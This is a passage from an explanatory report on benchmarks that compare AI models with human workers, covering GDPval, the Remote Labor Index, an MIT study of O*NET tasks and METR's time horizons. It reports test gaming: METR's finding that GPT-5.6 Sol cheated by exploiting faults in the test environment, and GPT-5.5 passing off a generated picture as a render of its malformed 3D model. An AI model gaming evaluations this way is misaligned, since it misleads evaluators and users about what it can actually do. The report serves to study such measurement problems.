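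The two approaches can lead to different classifications of the same model. Burden and colleagues use a common estimate of training computation, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, Llama 3.1 405B would pass the Commission's threshold of 10^23 operations after about 41 billion tokens, far fewer than such models normally train on. It is clearly general-purpose under the Commission's criterion but would fail an ability threshold of 4.0. A model with one billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would be large enough for Recital 98, but its 6 × 10^21 operations are well below the Commission's threshold.

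A company can estimate the computation used to train a model before training begins, without hiring anyone to take tests, but computation is a weaker guide to what the model can do. The 14-billion-parameter model that outscored Llama 3.1 405B has about a twenty-ninth as many parameters and learned partly from the output of a much stronger model.

### Adding people to Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their formula resembles Rasch's, but it predicts a model's average score on a whole benchmark and adds a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise with capability:

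score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (capability − difficulty)))

Few models have taken all the benchmarks, so the method relies on overlaps, like model C's results on the two exams. Ho and colleagues point out that, because the method uses averages for whole benchmarks, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight, though the questions are the same.

The rankings seem fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fits the Rasch formula to a different collection of results from AI agents, using the most successful harness for each model on each benchmark. Its ranking of 74 models correlates with Epoch's at 0.84.

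A ranking of models doesn't show how they compare with people, and Ho and colleagues say it isn't clear what GPT-5's capability of about 2.6 means. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tried to address this by adding groups of people to the data as if they were models. The groups' scores came from published studies.

| Group | Estimated capability | Human scores used | When leading models reach it |
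|---|---|---|---|
| Average human: crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | 2 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist: advanced education in another field | 1.54 | 4 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert: PhD-level specialist or professional | 2.54 | 3 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 | no date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | October 2027 (projected) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was as capable as the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, had a capability of 2.81. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.54 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts a score of 12% for the average human, 27% for the skilled generalist, 50% for the domain expert, 57% for GPT-5 and 88% for the top performer.

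The human data are very limited. One of the four scores for skilled generalists comes from a single computer science student, who got 40% on a mathematics test. One of the three for domain experts is an estimate by a benchmark's creators. The "top performer" combines a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the best player on GeoBench, a geography test, and no one is known to have both skills at that level. The counts in the table exclude a score on TriviaQA, a benchmark that the Lab lists but says it removed.

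The projection for 2027 depends on those two scores. The Lab gives a 95% confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but this doesn't include uncertainty about the level of the top performers. Its crossover dates imply that leading models gain about 0.8 units a year. If the true level of top performers were 0.8 units higher or lower, the date would move by about a year, which is more than the width of the interval. The projection also assumes that progress continues at a constant rate.

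The Lab had to remove eight benchmarks to get the expected order of people, because with them in the data, the average human came out above the domain experts. The eight included WinoGrande and ARC-AGI, whose designers wanted questions that were easy for people but hard for AI. Missing data explain part of the reversal, since crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests and experts had mostly taken difficult science exams. When the Lab filled some of the gaps by assuming that experts would get full marks on the easy tests, most expert groups moved back above the average human.

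Using a single scale is also a problem, because no one order of difficulty fits both people and models. Someone who can solve an advanced chemistry problem can almost certainly follow a simple story about where an object is, but a model may solve the chemistry problem and fail to follow the story. Even among models, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab accepts that several scales would be better and was working on a version with them.

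The Lab warns that a model at "domain expert level" can't necessarily replace experts at work. Benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long projects that need repeated revision. One reader objected that the group names were misleading, because average humans, skilled generalists and experts all still have jobs. The Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had done worse than leading models. Both points are right, and "scores like an expert on technical exams" would be a more accurate name for the level.

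### Experts know only part of their field

The term "expert level" can mislead even when it describes only exam results, because a test of a whole field covers more than any one expert knows. A physicist who studies superconductors may have forgotten most of her undergraduate astrophysics, and a neurologist may have forgotten the names of nerves that never matter in his clinic.

Suppose a physics test covers ten specialities equally. A physicist scores 95% in the two she works in and 60% in the other eight, for an average of 67%. A model that scores 75% in every speciality beats her overall but is well behind her in the two she would be hired for. If ten such experts answered only the questions in their own specialities, their combined score would be 95%, and the same model would be far below "expert level".

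Test designers therefore need to say whether each expert answered the whole test or only the part she knew. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, partly addresses this by comparing people in the relevant discipline with people from other disciplines. In the Lab's data, one group of specialists got 81%, another got 70%, and highly educated people from other fields got 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. The gap between the two specialist groups shows that even "PhD-level expert" isn't a fixed standard. The Lab wants to report future results separately for mathematics, coding, biology and other fields. That would help, though no biologist knows all of biology well.

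## Testing models on paid work across occupations

Technical exams leave out most of what people do at work, so some researchers test AI models on the work itself. They collect tasks from many occupations, have models do them, and ask people who know the work to judge the results. A model that did well enough across a wide enough range of occupations might deserve the label "expert level across the economy".

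Three large studies have taken this approach. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), professionals compared models' work with that of experienced people in the same occupation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete whole freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 2026) tested models on thousands of text-based tasks from O*NET, the database of US occupations.

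| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | MIT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | professionals' own work in 44 occupations | freelance projects, mostly from the Upwork website | task descriptions in O*NET |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (experts graded 220) | 240 | 6,648 |
| Time a person needs | median 4 hours, mean 8.6 | median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 | mostly 1 to 10 hours |
| Graders | professionals in the same occupation | trained evaluators and subject experts | workers with relevant job experience |
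| Pass rule | at least as good as a professional's work | at least as good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client | a manager could use it without edits |
| First results | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) | about 65% on 3- to 4-hour tasks (leading models of summer 2025) |
| Latest results | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) | above 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (leading models of summer 2025) |

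The latest figures range from 16% to 85%, mostly because researchers gave the models different tasks and set different standards for a pass.

### GDPval: blind comparisons with professionals

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations include software developers, lawyers and accountants, but also registered nurses, social workers and concierges.

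Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, a professional's finished product and, usually, some reference files. In an example on a 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a PDF guide to handling reservations. The task comes with one document listing the steps and another containing the screenshots.

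For 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three people judged each attempt. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

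In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0% and GPT-4o's was 12.5%. GPT-5 was better at calculations and following instructions, but lost mainly because of its formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its layouts and changed its harness, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by about five percentage points, with no change in its knowledge of law or accounting.

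They also estimated whether using a model would save a professional any time. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who needed 404 minutes per task on average. But someone has to check its work, which took 109 minutes, and redo the task if the result isn't good enough. If a professional redoes every task on which GPT-5 doesn't win, the expected time in minutes is:

4.5 (GPT-5's time) + 109 (checking) + 0.61 × 404 (redoing) ≈ 360

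That is only 11% less than doing everything by hand. By the same formula, a model this fast has to win about 28% of the time before it saves any time. GPT-4o's win rate was well below that, so checking and redoing its work would have taken longer than doing the work by hand. With a win rate of 85%, the expected time would fall to about 175 minutes, less than half the original.

The best models are now close to that win rate. The 2026 poster reports a top score of roughly 74% wins and ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI designed the test, published these results and sells the top-scoring model, so an independent check would be valuable.

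The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted GDPval to rank models against each other. It uses Elo points, a chess rating system in which the gap between two players predicts how often each will win. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, Astra's work would lose to Sol's about 56% of the time. Yet Astra did better than Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Astra may have scored lower on GDPval because it stopped working too soon, as it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. These ratings compare models only with other models, so they don't show how either would do against a professional.

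### The Remote Labor Index: work a client would accept

The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index. Hendrycks, who led the work on scoring ten mental abilities, is a co-author. The researchers hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They started with 550 projects, removed unsuitable ones, and added some from other sources to reach 240.

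The projects include architecture, animation, product design, game development and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the freelancer's finished work. The median price was $200, but some cost more than $10,000.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring the work with detailed checklists, but gave this up because a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Instead, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and each judges whether a reasonable client would accept it. The AI's work passes if a majority decide that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version.

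The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, partly because scores were low. When almost every project fails, even careless evaluators will usually agree. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each decision, far less than the GDPval graders. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI systems produce more complex work.

The best system in the first round was Manus, a commercial AI agent, which completed 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5 completed four. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI systems' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data collection.

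In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much better results. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists the same scores.

Fable 5 initially scored 16.1%, the figure in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 must have passed 35 of those 218, so it would have scored 14.6% on the full set even if it had failed the remaining 22. Its later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes out of 240.

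Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025. The maximum budget rose from $30 per project to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The newer systems also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety doesn't report running the 2025 models with the same resources, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

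The organisation also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the judge to match the evaluators' decisions on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, but people passed only 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a true render of its 3D model, which was malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover this. The judge ranked the systems in roughly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them.

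GDPval also has an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for human graders, and the freelance results are a good reason for caution. A grader that works well on one generation of models may score the next one too highly.

### Thousands of tasks from the O*NET database

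Mertens and colleagues tested a much wider range of occupations, but with less demanding tasks. They used GPT-4 to identify tasks on which a language model might reduce a worker's time by at least 10%. They then obtained up to two written examples of each task, 12,078 in all, and had five of their 41 models answer each one.

Workers who had done the relevant kind of job gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a hypothetical manager would judge each answer. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The workers didn't compare the answers with human-written ones.

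| Minimum rating | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 7: usable without edits | 60.0% |
| 8: as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9: better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

These averages include old and small models, so the leading models do better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models met the lowest of these standards about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% of the time in summer 2025. The paper appeared in July 2026 but has no results for 2026 models.

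The title refers to two ways AI might progress. In a "crashing wave", models suddenly become able to do a group of tasks that they used to fail. In a "rising tide", they gradually get better at tasks of all lengths. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, because success depended only weakly on how long a task takes. Their fitted curve across all models is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ minutes)))

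This gives a success rate of 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour one. A steep curve would fall from near-certain success to near-certain failure over a similar range.

The estimates for particular dates are less secure. In an earlier version of the study, with about 17,000 ratings, Mertens and colleagues estimated that leading models succeeded on 3- to 4-hour tasks about 50% of the time in spring 2024 and 65% in summer 2025. The July version's estimate for spring 2024 was 60% on 1.5-hour tasks. Given the slope of its curve, that implies about 58% on 3- to 4-hour tasks, roughly eight points above the earlier estimate for the same models. The estimated rate of progress changed less, from about 8 to 11 points a year in the first version to 8 to 10 in the second.

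If this progress continues, Mertens and colleagues project that leading models will produce usable answers to 88–97% of the tasks by 2030, depending on how long the tasks take. They project answers better than an average worker's on 78–91%. They treat this as a fast scenario because progress in computing power and research could both slow.

### Why the results differ so much

In 2025, GPT-5 had a 39% win rate on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

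The freelance projects take people longer, but this explains little of the gap. On the MIT curve, lengthening a task from 4 hours to 11.5 hours lowers the chance of success by only three percentage points. The Center for AI Safety found that success on its projects stayed level or rose slightly as projects took freelancers longer. Current models can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours. On GDPval, however, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Task length also predicts success better in software engineering, where METR uses it to measure AI progress.

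File types probably matter more. The MIT tasks required only text, while a freelance project may require a 3D model, a set of matching renders and a video. An AI agent has to operate the right software and check the result for errors, such as a house that has a different roof in two of the pictures. GDPval includes some of these formats, as well as documents, spreadsheets and slides. The mix of file types affects how models rank as well as their overall scores. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first GDPval results because it was good at visual formats, but, as The Decoder (2025) points out, it was still far behind people on plain text.

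The choice of tasks also affected the success rates. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks for which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would help, and this raised their success rate. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately went beyond software, research and writing, which models already did fairly well, and included many other kinds of work. A study that kept only tasks expected to be hard for models would presumably get much lower scores than either.

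This selection can make comparisons between occupations misleading. In the MIT study, models did best in installation, maintenance and repair, with a 69.0% success rate, and worst in legal work, with 49.8%. But the study excluded purely physical tasks, so a model could do well in the repair group without ever repairing a machine.

Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give models the information they need to finish the job. At work, people often have to find out what their boss wants and which of several files has the right numbers. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find data in a file, and GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out those details. This is a reason to expect worse results in an ordinary office, though it doesn't explain the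 gap between the two tests.

The pass rule can also change a score a lot. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons and 29% of the losing work was unfit for use, about 18% of all its work was unfit. By this rough calculation, it would have scored 82% if its work only had to be acceptable, instead of the 39% it scored when its work had to be better than a professional's.

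A preference test is harder to pass than an acceptance test if most professionals do more than the minimum. The Remote Labor Index combines the two: the work must be acceptable and must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's work does. The MIT study requires only that the work be acceptable, which helps explain its high scores.

Scores also depend on whether a benchmark gives partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, with outcomes that testers can verify. The top model on its leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of the tasks but had an overall score of 77.4%. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% and scored 73.1%. A developer could advertise either the pass rate or the overall score as its model's result on professional work.

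### Counting tasks, wages or occupations

Even if researchers agreed on every pass and fail, they could still get different results by weighting the tasks differently. Suppose an economy has only three occupations and a test lists 100 tasks. A model passes all of occupation A's tasks, half of B's and none of C's:

| Occupation | Tasks listed | Tasks passed | Share of all wages | Wages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
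| A | 50 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30 | 15 | 30% | 15% |
| C | 20 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 100% | 25% |

The model passes 65% of the tasks but covers only 25% of wages, assuming that each task in an occupation accounts for an equal share of its pay. It can do all the listed work in one of the three occupations, and the average of the three occupations' pass rates is 50%. A developer could truthfully advertise the 65%, but the 25% would be more relevant to a definition like the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to economically valuable work.

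Scores on these tests depend on how much each task counts. GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation, so concierges count as much as software developers, who together earn far more. The Remote Labor Index counts a small job and a $10,000 project equally in its main score, but it also reports the total value of the projects completed. The six projects that the AI agent Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value, compared with its main score of 2.5%.

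Weighting by wages isn't always better. Wages depend partly on how scarce a skill is, and a low-paid job may be essential. Automating half of an occupation's tasks also doesn't necessarily save an employer half the wages. If a pharmacist spends half her day on paperwork and the rest with customers, a program that does the paperwork may let her serve more customers, but the pharmacy still needs a pharmacist.

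Success rates for individual tasks are also a poor guide to whether a model could do a whole job unsupervised. Suppose a job involves twenty tasks a week and a model produces acceptable work 90% of the time. If its failures are independent, it will complete only about 12% of weeks without a failure (0.9 to the power of 20). In the other weeks, somebody has to catch the failures, and checking was the main cost of using GPT-5 even when its work was good.

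### What a list of tasks leaves out

GDPval can test the written parts of a nurse's job, such as drafting a care plan, updating a patient's records and preparing a leaflet about a new medicine. But nurses also lift patients, calm frightened relatives and notice when a patient who was chatty in the morning has gone quiet. This other work is at least as important, and a model could beat nurses at every written task without being able to do any of it.

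Patwardhan and colleagues exclude from GDPval physical work, communication between people, and tasks that require proprietary software or a lot of tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is what experienced people know but would find hard to write down, such as which customer's complaints are serious. Each task also requires a single response. GDPval covers the work of project managers, for instance, but its tasks can't involve calling a late supplier and deciding whether to believe their explanation.

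The Remote Labor Index leaves out coordination as well. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring because it requires interaction with the client and project management because it requires a team. They also excluded work whose success takes time to measure, such as improving a website's search ranking. They acknowledge that a system could complete every project in the index and still be worse than people at the kinds of work the index omits.

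Responsibility is even harder to include in a test. An engineer who approves a design accepts blame if it fails, and she may lose her licence. A model can't be held answerable in this way, though a test can measure how often it makes serious mistakes. When GPT-5's work on GDPval lost to a professional's, experts rated about 3% of it as catastrophic, a category that includes giving the wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. That is roughly 2% of all its work, or four or five such failures a year for someone who does one task every working day. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report a comparable rating of the professionals' work, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5 makes such mistakes more often than they do.

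Brand and Burnham (2026) of Epoch AI reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test called APEX-Agents in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect models that do better on these tests to be more useful in practice, but argue that high scores wouldn't show that AI can automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. This seems right. A rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is good evidence that AI agents can do more freelance work than before, but weak evidence about what happens to a freelancer's job.

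Task lists can also go out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and requesting AI in more kinds of work. Most of the projects with known dates in the Remote Labor Index are from the five years before its release. If clients increasingly give freelancers the work that AI can't do, a model may master the old projects without getting much better at the new ones.

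### Does beating a professional show a 90th-percentile result?

DeepMind's Level 3 requires a system to match the top tenth of skilled adults. A win on GDPval shows only that a model's work was better than one person's on one task. If that person is an accountant at the 40th percentile of her profession, the model could be anywhere from the 41st percentile to the 99th.

A model's win rate against many different people can show how it ranks among them. If a model beats a randomly chosen accountant at a particular task 85% of the time, it is at about the 85th percentile of accountants for that task. GPT-5.5's 84.9% rate of wins and ties does not necessarily mean that it is at the 85th percentile of professionals or has almost reached Level 3.

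An average over different tasks doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose a model beats every professional at 85 of 100 tasks and loses to every professional at the other 15, so that it wins 85% of the time. Under DeepMind's rule, which uses the lowest performance across most tasks, the model would be far above Level 3 if "most" meant 80% but far below it if "most" meant 90%. A model at the 85th percentile on all 100 tasks would have the same win rate but would be at Level 2 under either definition.

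GDPval's scoring method can make a percentile too high or too low. Counting ties as wins raises a model's score, and disagreement among graders tends to pull it toward 50%. For example, if a model's work is better 90% of the time and graders identify the better work 90% of the time, the model will win only 82% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

The professionals were also not typical of their occupations. They averaged 14 years' experience, and the researchers selected them partly for their record of recognition and promotion. A model that matches them half the time may rank well above the median worker in the occupation, and even higher among DeepMind's "skilled adults", who include beginners. GDPval could therefore understate a model's percentile, but calculating by how much would require testing ordinary members of each occupation.

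The MIT ratings can't settle this either. A 9 means an answer is better than an average worker's, so an answer at the 60th percentile could deserve a 9. The raters were also imagining the average worker, and people may disagree about how good that worker is.

To measure percentiles properly, researchers would have to give the same tasks to a large sample of people, as Burnell and colleagues propose for mental abilities. This would be expensive but feasible. GDPval's average task is worth about $391 at median wages. If 100 professionals in an occupation each did the same 30 tasks, their work would cost about $1.2 million, or about $52 million across all 44 occupations, excluding grading. Even then, a model that beat 90 of the 100 people could plausibly be anywhere from the 82nd to the 95th percentile of the whole occupation.

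### Every non-physical occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and experienced forecasters about future events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more demanding than most definitions.

The percentile is the same as for DeepMind's Level 3, but the comparison is with professionals instead of everyone who has the skill. The word "every" is also stricter than DeepMind's "most tasks". A system that outperformed 99% of lawyers, programmers and accountants but only 80% of social workers wouldn't qualify. The model in the example with three occupations wouldn't qualify either, regardless of the 65% of tasks and the 25% of wages, because it fails completely in occupation C.

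The Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

The condition makes these dates earlier. For example, a forecaster might think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. That forecaster's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The question also depends on the panel's agreement, not on a test. None of the three studies could settle it, since they cover too few kinds of work and don't measure percentiles.

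The Institute's forecast is compatible with the MIT projection that models will give usable answers to 88–97% of tasks by 2030. The MIT projection covers only text-based tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model could help with, and an answer passes if a manager could use it. A system could meet that standard in 2030 and still take many more years to match the best tenth of professionals in the last few occupations.

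## METR's time horizon and the problem of cheated tests

Tests of paid work count how many tasks a model passes, whereas METR estimates how long a task it can complete. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The scale has no named levels, so it doesn't require a boundary between "Competent" and "Expert".

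*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model, to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These times measure how hard the tasks are, not how long the models worked. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

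### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for one hour and four hours, that is two hours).
2. It gives the model a harness, adjusts the harness on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set.
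3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took.
4. It reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₁₀ h − log₁₀ t)))

Here t is the time people take, h is the model's horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. As in Rasch's formula, the chance of success is 1/2 when the two quantities being compared (t and h) are equal.

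The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, when its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

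The human times are less reliable than the formula suggests. The people METR timed have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project behind each task. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. A programmer who already knew the code might need much less time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the sample very small and biased. It is hard to tell whether the times are too long or too short overall, because unfamiliarity makes them longer, while leaving out people who failed probably makes them shorter.

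The data is weakest for long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest.

### From 50% to 80%

On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. These two figures imply a steepness of about 1.35, which is enough to extend the curve to higher success rates:

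| Success rate demanded | Length of task for people |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | about 7 seconds (calculated) |

The last two rows show only what the formula implies. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But the table shows why "this model can do five-hour tasks" is misleading without a success rate. A programmer who can quickly test new code may be happy with 50%, but someone who wants to send out a hundred letters without reading them needs a much higher rate.

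A horizon is also useful only where a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty. The MIT researchers' curve for text-based tasks has a steepness of just 0.27. Their study included many old and small models, and by their formula the average model would have a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. Neither figure would help anyone decide which tasks to give the model.

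### Mostly software, with clear answers

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, like GDPval's tasks, but a program can check the results.

Witkin cites METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. The tasks don't involve working or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes heavily. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

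METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, though much of the data was less robust. It found similar exponential growth across them but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If they varied by a factor of a thousand, a model with a five-hour horizon for one kind of work could have an 18-second horizon for another.

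A long time horizon is therefore evidence of performance in software, but only weak evidence of generality. Even in software, it doesn't show that a model has reached DeepMind's Level 3, because METR measures how long people need for a task, not what share of them the model outperforms. A model might complete half of all five-hour tasks when most skilled programmers, given enough time, would complete nearly all of them.

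### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended.

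METR had to decide how to score these attempts. For a simple example, imagine that a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. The table shows its success rate under three scoring rules, alongside METR's results for Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
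| Counts as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense for an employer, who gets nothing from a faked result. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the rule can underestimate its ability. The 11.3-hour figure could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success.

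Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The resulting figure of 270 hours shows, at most, how well the model can get a passing score by any means. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

Leaving out the cheated attempts means assuming that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. That would be wrong if it cheated mostly when a task was too hard for it. For Sol, this rule also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

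The scoring rule matters so much because only the long tasks test the limits of a strong model. As Lee explains, METR needs tasks that a model can solve and harder ones that it can't, so that the 50% point falls between them. Even Claude Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, solved some of the hardest tasks, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a model appears to pass nearly everything, the curve reaches 50% beyond the longest tasks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on this suite.

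METR did not call any of Sol's three figures a robust measurement. The intervals cover chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but not the choice of scoring rule, which changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR also thinks the prompts in the harness and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester using slightly different instructions might have measured a different time horizon for the same model.

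METR still thought that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but METR did not reach it through the test it had set out to run.

### The suite of November 2026

METR had been warning for months that it needed harder tasks. Its progress report for February 2026 described the expanded suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). On 20 November, METR published results from a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

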